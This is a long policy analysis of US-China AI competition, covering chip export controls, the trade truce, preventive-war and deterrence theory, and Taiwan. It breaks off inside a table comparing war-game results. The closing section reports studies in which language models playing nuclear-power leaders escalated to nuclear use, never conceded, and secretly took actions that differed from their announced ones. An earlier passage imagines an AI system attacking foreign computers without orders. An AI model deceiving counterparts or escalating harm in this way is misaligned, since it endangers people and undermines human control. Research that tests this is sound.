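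There is less evidence that the controls have delayed model releases. FDD reported in late 2025 that Chinese developers were struggling to improve their models or serve more users without better hardware. Kyle Chan told Congress that start-ups lacked money as well as chips, so it is hard to attribute the whole delay to the controls. The November rule is less than three weeks old, and any effect on model releases would take months to appear.

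Chinese-made chips cannot yet fill the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and estimates that Huawei's best chip has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies data to an AI chip. Without foreign memory, Huawei's compute production could fall to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate that Huawei's flagship AI site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI site.

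### Do the controls slow a dangerous rival, or confirm that it has one?

Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have world-class researchers and that a shortage of compute keeps them behind. It also says that the Communist Party already uses AI to censor, repress dissidents, hack foreign governments and companies, and strengthen its army. If that is right, delaying Chinese developers keeps the best tools from the party for longer. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029.

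Supporters of controls also deny that the controls created China's drive for self-reliance. *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, from the conservative think tank American Compass, says that China already has the motive to close the gap in chips and that selling it chips or chipmaking equipment would help it do so. Beijing's refusal to let companies buy the H200 is good evidence of that motive. If Beijing wanted self-reliance only as protection against American bans, it should have been glad when the ban was lifted, unless it expected Washington to reimpose it.

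Chinese leaders had reason to expect that. American policy on chips for China has changed several times since 2022, and the November rule gave Beijing another reason to doubt any promise of restraint from BIS. As WilmerHale points out, BIS used to advise that selling computing power as a service was outside its rules. It now holds that the 2023 rule covered such sales all along, so companies that relied on the old advice may have been breaking American law for three years.

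The scope of the controls also makes it reasonable to see them as containment. Washington justifies them on national security grounds, but Morrison Foerster describes their aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to compute for civilian as well as military AI. The threshold of 760 H100s is low enough to cover companies that only run chatbots for many customers. American officials exempted recommender systems, which suggests that they were not trying to damage every Chinese technology business. But a Chinese official reading the list of restricted goods would struggle to tell which civilian uses Washington accepted.

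Whether the controls are worth that suspicion depends partly on how well China's own chipmakers do. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), from a research company that specialises in China, compares two American policies. In one, Trump makes deals, and Chinese companies rent compute through American cloud providers. In the other, Washington enforces the controls strictly and withdraws permission to sell the H200. The table shows how many times as much compute the United States would have as Chinese companies. (The sixteenfold lead given earlier compares only the top developers.)

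| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals and rented compute | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If the controls have no effect on Chinese chipmaking, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead whether that chipmaking grows slowly or quickly. But if the critics are right, the controls themselves turn slow growth into fast growth by giving Huawei customers it would not otherwise have. The comparison for 2030 is then between deals with slow growth and strict controls with fast growth, and the American lead is fivefold either way. The only remaining advantage of strict controls would be a larger lead in 2027.

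That larger lead matters most to people who expect AI to start improving itself within a couple of years and give the leader a lasting advantage. Rhodium sees the pace of AI development as the central disagreement. Anthropic and many supporters of controls think little time is left, while Jensen Huang and his allies expect more gradual progress and would rather keep China dependent on American chips. Beijing's refusal to buy the H200 has damaged that plan, but China still wants to rent American chips abroad, so the United States has some dependence left to bargain with.

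### Why the tech war has not got worse

Each government can hurt the other quickly. China can withhold rare earths and magnets that American factories need, and the United States can cut off chips, chipmaking tools and a large market. Both have now seen this happen and have chosen to pause.

The protection is weakening because each side is trying to depend less on the other. China's magnet exports reached a record 41,892 tonnes between January and August 2026, but only 9.6% went to the United States, the lowest share on record, according to figures cited by aktiencheck.de. From 1 January, American defence contractors may no longer buy magnets made with Chinese materials. On the same day as the robot controls, several American agencies warned companies that Beijing was trying to stop them from moving their supply chains out of China. Once Washington has other sources of minerals and Beijing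 has enough chips of its own, threats to cut off supply will restrain both less.

The leaders have also kept meeting. Trump went to Beijing in May, Xi went to Washington in September, and the two met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after BIS posted its rule for inspection. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls" and sees Trump as its best chance.

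Relying on Trump has limits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments helped draft the November rule, sat beside him in Shenzhen. Trump has two years left in office, and Democrats who want stricter chip controls take over Congress in January. Friendly meetings can delay Chinese retaliation, as one seems to have done in November, but they haven't stopped American agencies from writing new rules.

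### What the summits agreed

The May summit led to a Board of Trade, a forum for officials to discuss selected trade disputes. At the Washington summit in September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

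The AI channel would let the governments contact each other about a serious incident, such as an AI system that attacked foreign computers without orders. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), Bessent had talked with the Chinese side about making the channel part of a regular dialogue on AI, with another meeting in Shenzhen. After that meeting, the Chinese government promised greater cooperation on AI, which is vaguer than what the two sides had announced in September. The military work is further behind, since the governments agreed only to speed it up.

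The Board of Trade has made the most progress. It held its first formal session by video on 13 November and has a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of each country's imports, though the Shenzhen meeting set no start date. Bessent said in September that China was buying the 25 million tonnes of American soybeans it had promised but was falling short on other farm goods.

As the two governments have described them, these arrangements commit officials to talk but do not limit which chips Washington may restrict or which minerals Beijing may withhold. No outside body can rule that either government has violated them. In November, China accused the United States of violating the leaders' understandings, but could only threaten to retaliate.

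Even a non-binding AI channel could keep officials from mistaking an accident for an attack, the danger Xiao warned of. It would help only if the official who answers knows what happened and the other side believes the answer. A government under suspicion would also have to admit that it had lost control of an AI system, possibly a secret one. Suspicion from the chip dispute makes that admission harder to make and the answer harder to believe, so the restrictions could weaken the channel even if they never lead to another round of tariffs.

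### If the truce lapses on 10 January

The Russian newspaper AiF (2026) reports that Trump and Xi plan to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and that Trump told Fox News in early December that Xi would come. Several deadlines come after the meeting.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2026 | China's robot licences begin |
| 10 January 2027 | The Busan truce expires |
| 25 January | American officials hold a hearing on the 20% tariff |
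| 27 January | China's pause on the mineral ban expires |
| 17 February | Overseas data centres already serving Chinese companies need licences |

If the truce lapses, the Chinese measures it suspended come back into force. Aktiencheck.de, summarising other reports, lists these measures as wider rare-earth controls, an extra 24% tariff on American goods on top of the current 10%, port fees on ships linked to the United States, and sanctions on 27 American companies. The ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony would return 17 days later unless Beijing extended its pause again.

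Some of these measures would do less damage than the list suggests. Rare-earth controls work through licences, so Chinese officials could approve most sales, refuse a few, and change the proportion from week to week. Tariffs and port fees would take effect in full immediately. The American tariff could not start before the hearing on 25 January, so Beijing's measures would be back for about two weeks before Washington's could return. American officials might use that time to negotiate, or to tighten the chip rules, which requires no hearing.

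Another short extension is the most likely result. In September the two governments agreed to an extension seven weeks before the deadline, and in November Beijing renewed its mineral pause days before it expired, despite its anger about the new rule. Both leaders have reasons to avoid a fight this winter. But the original truce ran for a year, while the last two extensions were for two months each. Another two-month extension agreed in Miami would expire in March, after the data centres' licence deadline and while the new Congress is working on chip controls.

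## Would either country attack to stop the other's AI programme?

Governments can lift tariffs and licence rules when relations improve, but a big enough lead in AI might be permanent. A government that expected to fall behind for good might attack while it still could. A preventive attack on AI companies or data centres would be the clearest case of an AI war.

### Why a state might fight before it falls behind

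War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so the political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why they don't make a deal instead. One of his answers was the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its strength later, but nobody can hold it to the promise. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a large, fast shift in power can rule out every peaceful bargain, even if both sides know exactly how strong each one is.

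Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 100, of which 10 comes this year and 90 later. If they fight now, A has a 60% chance of winning everything and each side loses 10 in the war, so fighting is worth 50 to A. By next year, A's chance of winning will have fallen to 20%. B could then get 62 by fighting (80% of 90, minus 10), so it would leave A with at most 28. Even if B gives up all of this year's 10, A can get at most 38 by waiting, which is less than 50, so it attacks now.

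Both states would rather accept a deal that gave A 55 and B 45 than fight now. But next year B would have to settle for 45 when it could get 62 by fighting. A can foresee this, so it won't accept B's promise to keep the deal, even if B means it.

| What A expects next year | Cost of war to each side | Value to A of fighting now | Most A can get by waiting | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
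| A still has a 60% chance of winning | 10 | 50 | 74 | Yes |
| A's chance falls to 20% | 10 | 50 | 38 | No |
| A's chance falls to 20% | 30 | 30 | 58 | Yes |
| A has no chance, and B can attack for free | 10 this year | 50 | 10 | No |

In the third row, a deal is possible because war would do so much damage that B will still want to avoid it next year. The last row shows a decisive strategic advantage. B would have nothing left to lose by fighting, so A could not count on keeping anything.

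Nuclear weapons make war far more damaging than these figures assume. Suppose A would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war and is considering a limited strike whose only downside is the risk of such a war. If A is certain that B is about to gain a decisive advantage, it should accept a risk of up to 5%. If A thinks there is only a 10% chance of that, and expects to keep its present 60 otherwise, it should accept no more than 0.5%. The decision therefore depends heavily on how confident a leader is in forecasts about AI, and how confident they are that a limited strike would stay limited.

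### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the fear of being left behind could keep the peace. Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had both pressed Washington to compete harder with China, but here they join Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, in arguing against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They expect that China would not wait for such a project to finish, since China would be in danger whether the Americans controlled the superintelligence or lost control of it.

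Hendrycks and colleagues propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", a name modelled on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under this idea, any state that tries to build superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. Rivals could start with spying and secret sabotage, then move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues say that this is already the default, because large data centres are very hard to protect. They estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. They hope the result will be a stalemate that delays superintelligence without long treaty negotiations.

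They still want governments to maintain the stalemate deliberately. Each government would make clear in advance how it would escalate, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. They cite as a precedent the 1972 treaty in which Washington and Moscow limited missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate if someone attacks it, but under this scheme a state threatens to attack a rival that has only built something. If the threat failed to deter the rival and the state carried it out, it would be launching a preventive attack.

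Critics also doubt that the sabotage would work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, points out that without nuclear weapons neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. *Against racing to AGI* adds that progress also comes from better algorithms and chips, so destroying data centres would slow a rival but not stop it. Even in war, states have rarely done severe, targeted damage by cyberattack. AI companies could also use their own models to find and fix security weaknesses, which would make secret sabotage harder and the deterrent more dependent on missiles.

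It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. The RAND essay identifies no obvious threshold and expresses doubt that intelligence on a rival's progress would be good enough to justify a war. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about AI research that runs without people, which they distinguish from today's AI-assisted research. But AI already does much of the work of building new models, and its share is growing gradually, so a foreign intelligence agency would have to guess how much of a company's research people were still doing. In one scenario in *Against racing to AGI*, a government wrongly concludes that its rival is training its most advanced AI in a particular data centre, and considers firing missiles at it.

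China may not know whom to threaten. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that private companies make many of the key decisions about American AI, though the government would probably take a larger role if China began sabotaging them. Until it did, China would be threatening the US government over work that the government was not directing.

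A threat of open attack between nuclear powers is hard to believe. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. A threat of secret sabotage is easier to believe, since the attacker can deny carrying it out. Karl Mueller of RAND explains in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that this deniability also makes it hard for the victim to deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. Sabotage therefore seems much more likely than missile strikes. Fighting could still break out if the victim traced the sabotage, or if either country blamed the other for an accident.

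*Against racing to AGI* doesn't reject deterrence outright, since it could buy time for safety research if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage seemed close. Deterrence might lead to nuclear escalation, but so might an unrestrained race, and the paper doesn't settle which is more dangerous.

### Does racing provoke the attack it is meant to prevent?

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence could provoke an attack. They start from the belief of the race's supporters that the first state with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. To be decisive, the advantage would have to come suddenly, or other states could keep pace, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. A nuclear-armed rival that believed all this would see an American project as a threat to its survival. It might gamble on a limited attack,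 perhaps without nuclear weapons, hoping that Washington would not risk a nuclear war in reply.

According to one analysis, the United States has only three ways to race China on AI without a serious risk of war, and each one undermines the case for racing.

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
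- The United States might hide its progress. Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely, since a rival could monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
- China might think it could win, and so prefer racing to attacking. But then the race would have to be close, and the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.

Secrecy creates a further dilemma for the United States. If China can steal American research, it can keep up, and the United States gains little from racing. But if tight security makes theft impossible, an attack becomes China's only way to close the gap. Security measures that concentrate the work in a few places would also make it easier to destroy.

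Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which players who fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about real governments, because players don't face the deaths that a real miscalculation could cause. Katzke and Futerman also point out that American advocates have given China and Russia reasons to worry. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei hoped that AI could give democracies an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the dominance the United States enjoyed when the Soviet Union collapsed.

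Their argument is strong against anyone who wants a crash programme in the belief that superintelligence would let its owner dominate every rival. They don't show that such dominance is possible, or claim to. The argument also applies less well to the AI race of 2026, in which companies build better models mainly to sell them. Beijing may find it hard to tell when an ordinary product becomes a bid for dominance, and may easily put off deciding.

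China might also choose not to attack even if it expected to lose the AI race. Mueller suggests it might be content to keep following closely behind the United States.

### Is the leader or the laggard more likely to attack?

The RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) analyses three scenarios in which AGI might tempt a state to start a war. It concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

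This finding is plausible because a country that had AGI first would be at the peak of its advantage and could expect to lose it as others caught up, which would put it in the position of state A. It would also know that AGI worked, while a country trying to prevent a monopoly would have to act on a forecast. The finding suggests that if AGI did lead to a preventive war, the United States would be more likely than China to attack, since it is ahead.

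The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve that monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, a British philosopher usually known for his pacifism, proposed preventive nuclear strikes, but Washington did not carry them out and the Soviet Union tested a bomb. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. In both cases the weapon was real and its importance was obvious, so it would be surprising if leaders acted more boldly against a less certain danger from AI.

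An attack depends mainly on whether people believe in powerful AI. The newsletter Import AI summarises RAND's answer to whether the AI race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". According to the newsletter, this creates a dilemma for government advisers, because warning leaders about powerful AI may help them prepare for it but may also give them a reason to attack.

A country also has less reason to attack if it depends less on being ahead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, whichever country is ahead. In the example, A attacks because its chance of winning will drop to 20%. If better defences kept that chance above a third, the two states could make a deal.

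### Could AI shift the balance of power that far?

Leads in AI are hard to keep, so a state that falls behind has less drastic options than war, such as stealing its rival's models. According to *Against racing to AGI*, AI companies generally reach only the second or third level on a five-level security scale, where the fifth means a company can withstand the best-resourced state hackers. Even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. A government that steals a finished model gets much of the benefit of its rival's work. It still needs chips to run the model and skilled people to improve it, and China is short of chips, so theft would shorten an American lead without ending it.

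Nuclear weapons may matter more than leaks. Fearon, who described the commitment problem in 1995, argues in a chapter for the same collection as Mueller's that AGI is unlikely to give any state a decisive advantage over a well-armed nuclear power. He concludes that fear of such an advantage does not justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack. A state could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying almost all of its rival's weapons at once or by building a nearly perfect defence.

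A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Even if there were only 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be about 37%. The defender could also add decoys and move its weapons at random, and even a superintelligence couldn't predict those movements without information about them.

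Missile defence has similar problems, since the attacker can add decoys, change the missiles' paths or deliver the warheads in some other way. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but whose small nuclear arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. He infers that even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

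LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that the winner of the AGI race won't rule the world if nuclear deterrence stays intact. If AGI undermines deterrence, LawAI sees it as a grave danger to international security whoever wins.

Fearon's case is persuasive for today's weapons and any AI that resembles today's. It is weaker for superintelligence, and he admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. Rendall and colleagues say that people speculating about what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon also accepts that governments might respond to improved AI with costly or dangerous changes to their nuclear forces. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and that the greater risk is that in a severe crisis each side will fear the other is about to strike first. That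 fear could be dangerous even if the technology behind it didn't work.

### Would a faster race be a steadier one?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in the same collection that the danger lies mainly in the period before AGI, when governments are unsure what their rivals have or intend. The longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge each other. She therefore favours fast, reasonably open progress, and thinks AGI could then help leaders forecast how a rival would respond to sanctions or a blockade.

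Her argument assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published tests and the size of training runs. That is doubtful in late 2026, when American companies have strong models they haven't released. In another chapter, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns that speed itself leads companies to neglect safety and security.

Kreps's remedy of better information also addresses only one cause of war, which is that states misjudge each other. In the example above, A attacks even though both A and B know every number. If AGI were about to give one country a decisive advantage, openness would show its rival how little time it had left. Fast progress would also leave less time to negotiate, and in Powell's theory, rapid shifts in power are the dangerous ones. Kreps's proposal is therefore reassuring only if Fearon is right that the shift in power will be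 limited.

### Do the leaders believe in superintelligence now?

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that policymakers were likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody had built it. They thought this would make leaders less likely to start a war over superintelligence, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it.

This doubt is weaker than it was a year ago. Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and the White House put the words "Super Intelligence" in the title of its accord with AI companies. Official language in China has hardened too, and the two presidents have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. But when Xi spoke in February about concentrating the state's resources, he did not go so far as to say that superintelligence is close.

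The two governments' actions suggest that neither expects a decisive advantage soon. A Chinese leader who thought the next year or two would permanently settle the balance of power would have bought every H200 chip Trump was willing to sell, and an American leader who thought so would hardly have offered them. American officials have since tightened the rules on rented chips, but a licence rule that allows 90 days for applications suggests they don't expect an emergency.

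But beliefs can change quickly, as American officials' did after ChatGPT's release. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if it became evident that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. They note that the United States took such a risk over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They also warn that an AI race could help turn a crisis over Taiwan into war.

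The evidence would probably be ambiguous at first. An American company might report that AI now did nearly all of its research, or Chinese leaders might hear rumours about a model that nobody outside the company could test. Instead of attacking, they could steal the model, copy its methods or give all of China's best chips to one project. Any of these would do China far less harm than a war with the United States. An attack would become more tempting if these options failed, or if Chinese leaders thought there was no time to try them.

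## Does the contest over chips and AI make a war over Taiwan more likely?

The United States and China are more likely to fight over Taiwan than over a data centre, and their dispute about the island is much older than modern AI. The Chinese Nationalists retreated there when they lost the civil war to the Communists, who have vowed ever since to take control of it (ABC News, *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan*, 2026). For decades the Nationalists claimed to be the rightful government of all China (The Straits Times, *Trump and Xi didn't 'talk much' about Taiwan*). Taiwan is now a democracy of 23 million people, and its government says they must decide its future. The United States has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan but sells it weapons.

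Xi Jinping has tied his personal legacy to bringing Taiwan under Communist Party rule in his lifetime, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026). He would presumably want the island even if it made no chips. Chips and AI could still affect when China attacks, whether the United States joins in, and how easily a crisis escalates.

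### Do Taiwan's factories protect it?

According to the news site Domino Theory, people who call Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield" argue that China will not invade because a war would cut off its own supply of chips. They also argue that the United States and others might intervene to protect their own supply.

The usual evidence that dependence on Taiwanese chips restrains China comes from August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China held large military exercises and fired missiles, but it mostly limited its economic sanctions to farm goods. Copeland (2022), in *When Trade Leads to War*, notes that officials carefully left semiconductors alone. Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* also argues that this dependence limits China's retaliation. But China might accept damage to its own industry over something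 it cares about far more than a visit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* (2023) concludes that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic cost.

The claim about American intervention has a different weakness. A war or blockade would cost the world economy trillions of dollars, so the United States has strong reason to prevent one. But once fighting started, the factories would probably stop, and winning battles nearby would not restart them. McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, rejects chips as a reason for the United States to fight. Chinese leaders can reason the same way, so they may doubt that the United States would send its navy because American companies need chips.

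### Are the factories a prize?

Others fear that Taiwan's chip factories make an attack more likely. Copeland reports that in June 2022 a prominent Chinese economist said China should seize the factories if the United States ever imposed sanctions on it like those on Russia.

China probably could not keep TSMC's plants running if it seized them. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) lists what TSMC needs from abroad, including Dutch lithography machines with German light sources and optics, American design software and Japanese chemicals. ASML and TSMC can also reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely. Pham and Scholten accept that China would have a strong incentive to invade if TSMC could make its best chips from Taiwanese inputs alone. They therefore argue that the whole supply network deters China.

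Some Americans want a plan to destroy Taiwan's chip factories if China invades. According to another article from the Council on Foreign Relations, this proposal overstates the role of chips in the dispute and would help Beijing turn Taiwanese people against the United States.

Beijing could also gain if Taiwan's chip factories shut down, even if China never ran them. Most of the chips behind the American lead in compute come from Taiwan, and Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 Taiwanese suppliers. If a blockade closed the factories, American developers would keep the chips they had but could buy far fewer new ones, while Huawei could still get chips from factories in mainland China. The closure would also do serious harm to China, which still depends on foreign chips and memory. Only a leader who expected the American lead to become permanent would accept that harm, and Xi does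 not seem to expect that to happen soon.

### What changes as both countries make more chips at home

President Trump expects the United States to have half of the world's chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029, largely because of TSMC's plants in Arizona. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts the plants will matter in time, because their builders face shortages of labour and water. According to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, Taiwanese companies promised under a January 2026 trade agreement to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government promised $250 billion in credit to support them.

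If the United States could make all its own chips, it would lose one reason to defend Taiwan, though Beijing could no longer threaten the American AI industry by blockading the island. Stimson expects the present deals to strengthen the American interest in defending Taiwan, because joint investment ties American companies more closely to Taiwanese ones. Both can be true, according to Pham and Scholten. A TSMC plant in Arizona adds a spare factory to a network that still runs through Taiwan, Japan and Europe, whereas a complete supply chain inside the United States would replace that network.

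China's progress in making its own chips also has two opposing effects on the risk of war. Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made abroad, including by TSMC. This suggests that the government isn't planning to capture TSMC for its chips. But the less China needs Taiwan's factories, the less it would lose if a war destroyed them. Since seizing the factories never looked workable, China's progress probably makes war more likely on balance.

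Pham and Scholten say American export controls speed up China's move away from the supply chain by giving it a reason to leave. They admit their case assumes the danger of war is spread fairly evenly over the coming years. Someone who expects the greatest danger before 2030 could reasonably prefer to keep China's technology behind now, even if that makes China less dependent later.

China would also lose more than chips in a war over Taiwan. The Lowy Institute's *Why deglobalisation brings war closer over Taiwan* points to its imports of oil, iron ore and soybeans. Self-sufficiency in chips would therefore remove one restraint on China but leave several larger ones.

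### When a state expects to lose its trade

Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, thinks that leaders respond less to current trade than to the trade they expect later. A state has a reason to keep the peace if it expects good trade, but if it depends on imports and expects others to cut them off, it foresees its own decline and may fight to secure what it needs.

Suppose a state earns 10 a year from trade that a war would end. If it expects the trade to last ten more years, war would cost it 100 in lost trade. If it expects an embargo next year, war would cost it only 10. Its trade today is the same in both cases, so an outsider can't tell from current trade figures how much the fear of losing trade still restrains it from war.

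Copeland's main example is Japan, which imported 93% of its oil, as Time reported in 1941. That July, Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, now part of Vietnam. Washington froze Japanese assets on 26 July, which in effect cut off the oil. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, Japan expected to run out of fuel oil in two years, and Washington would restore trade only if Japan left its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdrew its forces from China and Indochina. *Data commentary*, published by Japan's archive of Asian historical records (JACAR), describes growing fear in the army that the country would run out of resources.

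On 6 September Japan's leaders met before the emperor and gave diplomacy until early October to reverse the embargo. If it failed, Japan would attack British and American bases and take the oil of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, according to *Japanese Weigh Diplomacy vs. War with U.S.* Japan attacked in December.

The deadline supports Copeland, because each month of talks used up oil that the navy needed for a war. But according to the same account, the army and navy had made southward expansion national policy in July 1940, a year before the freeze. Washington imposed the freeze because Japan was already expanding. Citizendium's *Japanese decision for war in 1941* quotes a study by the historian Jeffrey Record, who concluded that Japan went to war out of pride as well as because of the threat to its economy. The embargo therefore explains the timing of the attack better than it explains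 Japan's ambitions. American chip controls might similarly affect when Beijing acts on its existing claim to Taiwan.

### How far are chips like oil?

Copeland applied the theory to Taiwan in August 2022. He wrote that China's hope of catching up with the United States depended on Taiwanese chips, and that if Beijing suspected Washington would cut off the supply, it might decide to take the island before China declined. He advised the Biden administration to assure Beijing that the chips would keep coming. Two months later, the administration imposed its first broad controls on advanced chips.

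China has not attacked in the four years since. It has subsidized its chipmakers, found ways around the rules and used its minerals to bargain. This counts against a strong version of the theory, in which losing access to the best chips would be enough to start a war. The test is incomplete, though, because Chinese companies never faced a full embargo and could still smuggle chips or rent them abroad. The November 2026 rule closes more of these routes.

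Chips also differ from oil in ways that reduce the pressure to fight. A chip keeps working for years, whereas a navy burns its oil, so an embargo would slow the growth of China's computing power without stopping the computers it already has. Japan could hope to pump oil from captured wells, but China could not run TSMC's factories without foreign suppliers. China also makes some of its own chips and can retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, whereas the Americans and the British controlled the oil that Japan needed.

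The closest parallel is in how leaders judge the time they have. If Beijing came to believe that every year without advanced chips left it further behind in a technology that decides wars, it would have a forecast similar to Japan's two-year one.

### How AI could make a crisis harder to stop

A crisis could begin for ordinary reasons, such as a collision during one of China's daily air and naval patrols around Taiwan. AI might then leave leaders less time to decide. A military that can pick targets as fast as the Pentagon did in Iran gains more by striking first, and an enemy that knows this has a reason to act sooner. AI can also give leaders a clearer picture more quickly, but this helps only if they use the time saved to check what happened.

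Leaders may also misjudge how strong the two sides are. Each government can test its own AI-guided weapons, but neither has fought an opponent with equally good ones. Suppose the two are in dispute over something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. If both expect a 50% chance of winning, fighting is worth 40 to each, and both would prefer any compromise that gives each more than 40. If each thinks its AI gives it a 65% chance, which can't be true of both, fighting seems worth 55 to each. No division of 100 gives both of them 55, so they fight.

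Accidents add to the danger because, as Xiao warned, a government could mistake a malfunction for an attack. This is most likely where both sides' unmanned aircraft and ships operate close together, as they might during a blockade. The planned channel for AI incidents may be too slow to help, since officials might need hours to learn why a drone had fired, and the side it hit might respond before then.

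### What language models do in war games

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Language models could still influence those decisions by summarising reports or drafting options, so researchers have begun to test how the models behave in simulated crises.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced what they would do, then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in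 the other two cases a rule that simulated accidents turned a smaller nuclear move by GPT-5.2 into a full attack.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Sometimes that side decided to benefit from looking reckless.

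*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) got very different results from eight American and Chinese models, which gave about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions. In the crisis questions, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but chose to use them in fewer than 2%.

Part of the gap arises because one study counted whole games and the other counted single answers. Payne's games involved about 31 decisions each, so even a 2% chance of nuclear use per decision would lead to nuclear use in nearly half of the games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up. Payne's games had winners and losers, and some scenarios included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again.

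*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used a more extreme set-up. Nine models each advised a country that could win a game at once by launching a nuclear weapon, with no possibility of retaliation and no mention of civilians. GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, so comparing its results shows how much a model's behaviour depends on the set-up.

| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it used nuclear weapons |
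|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question with five possible answers | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | A long game against another model | 17% of its games |
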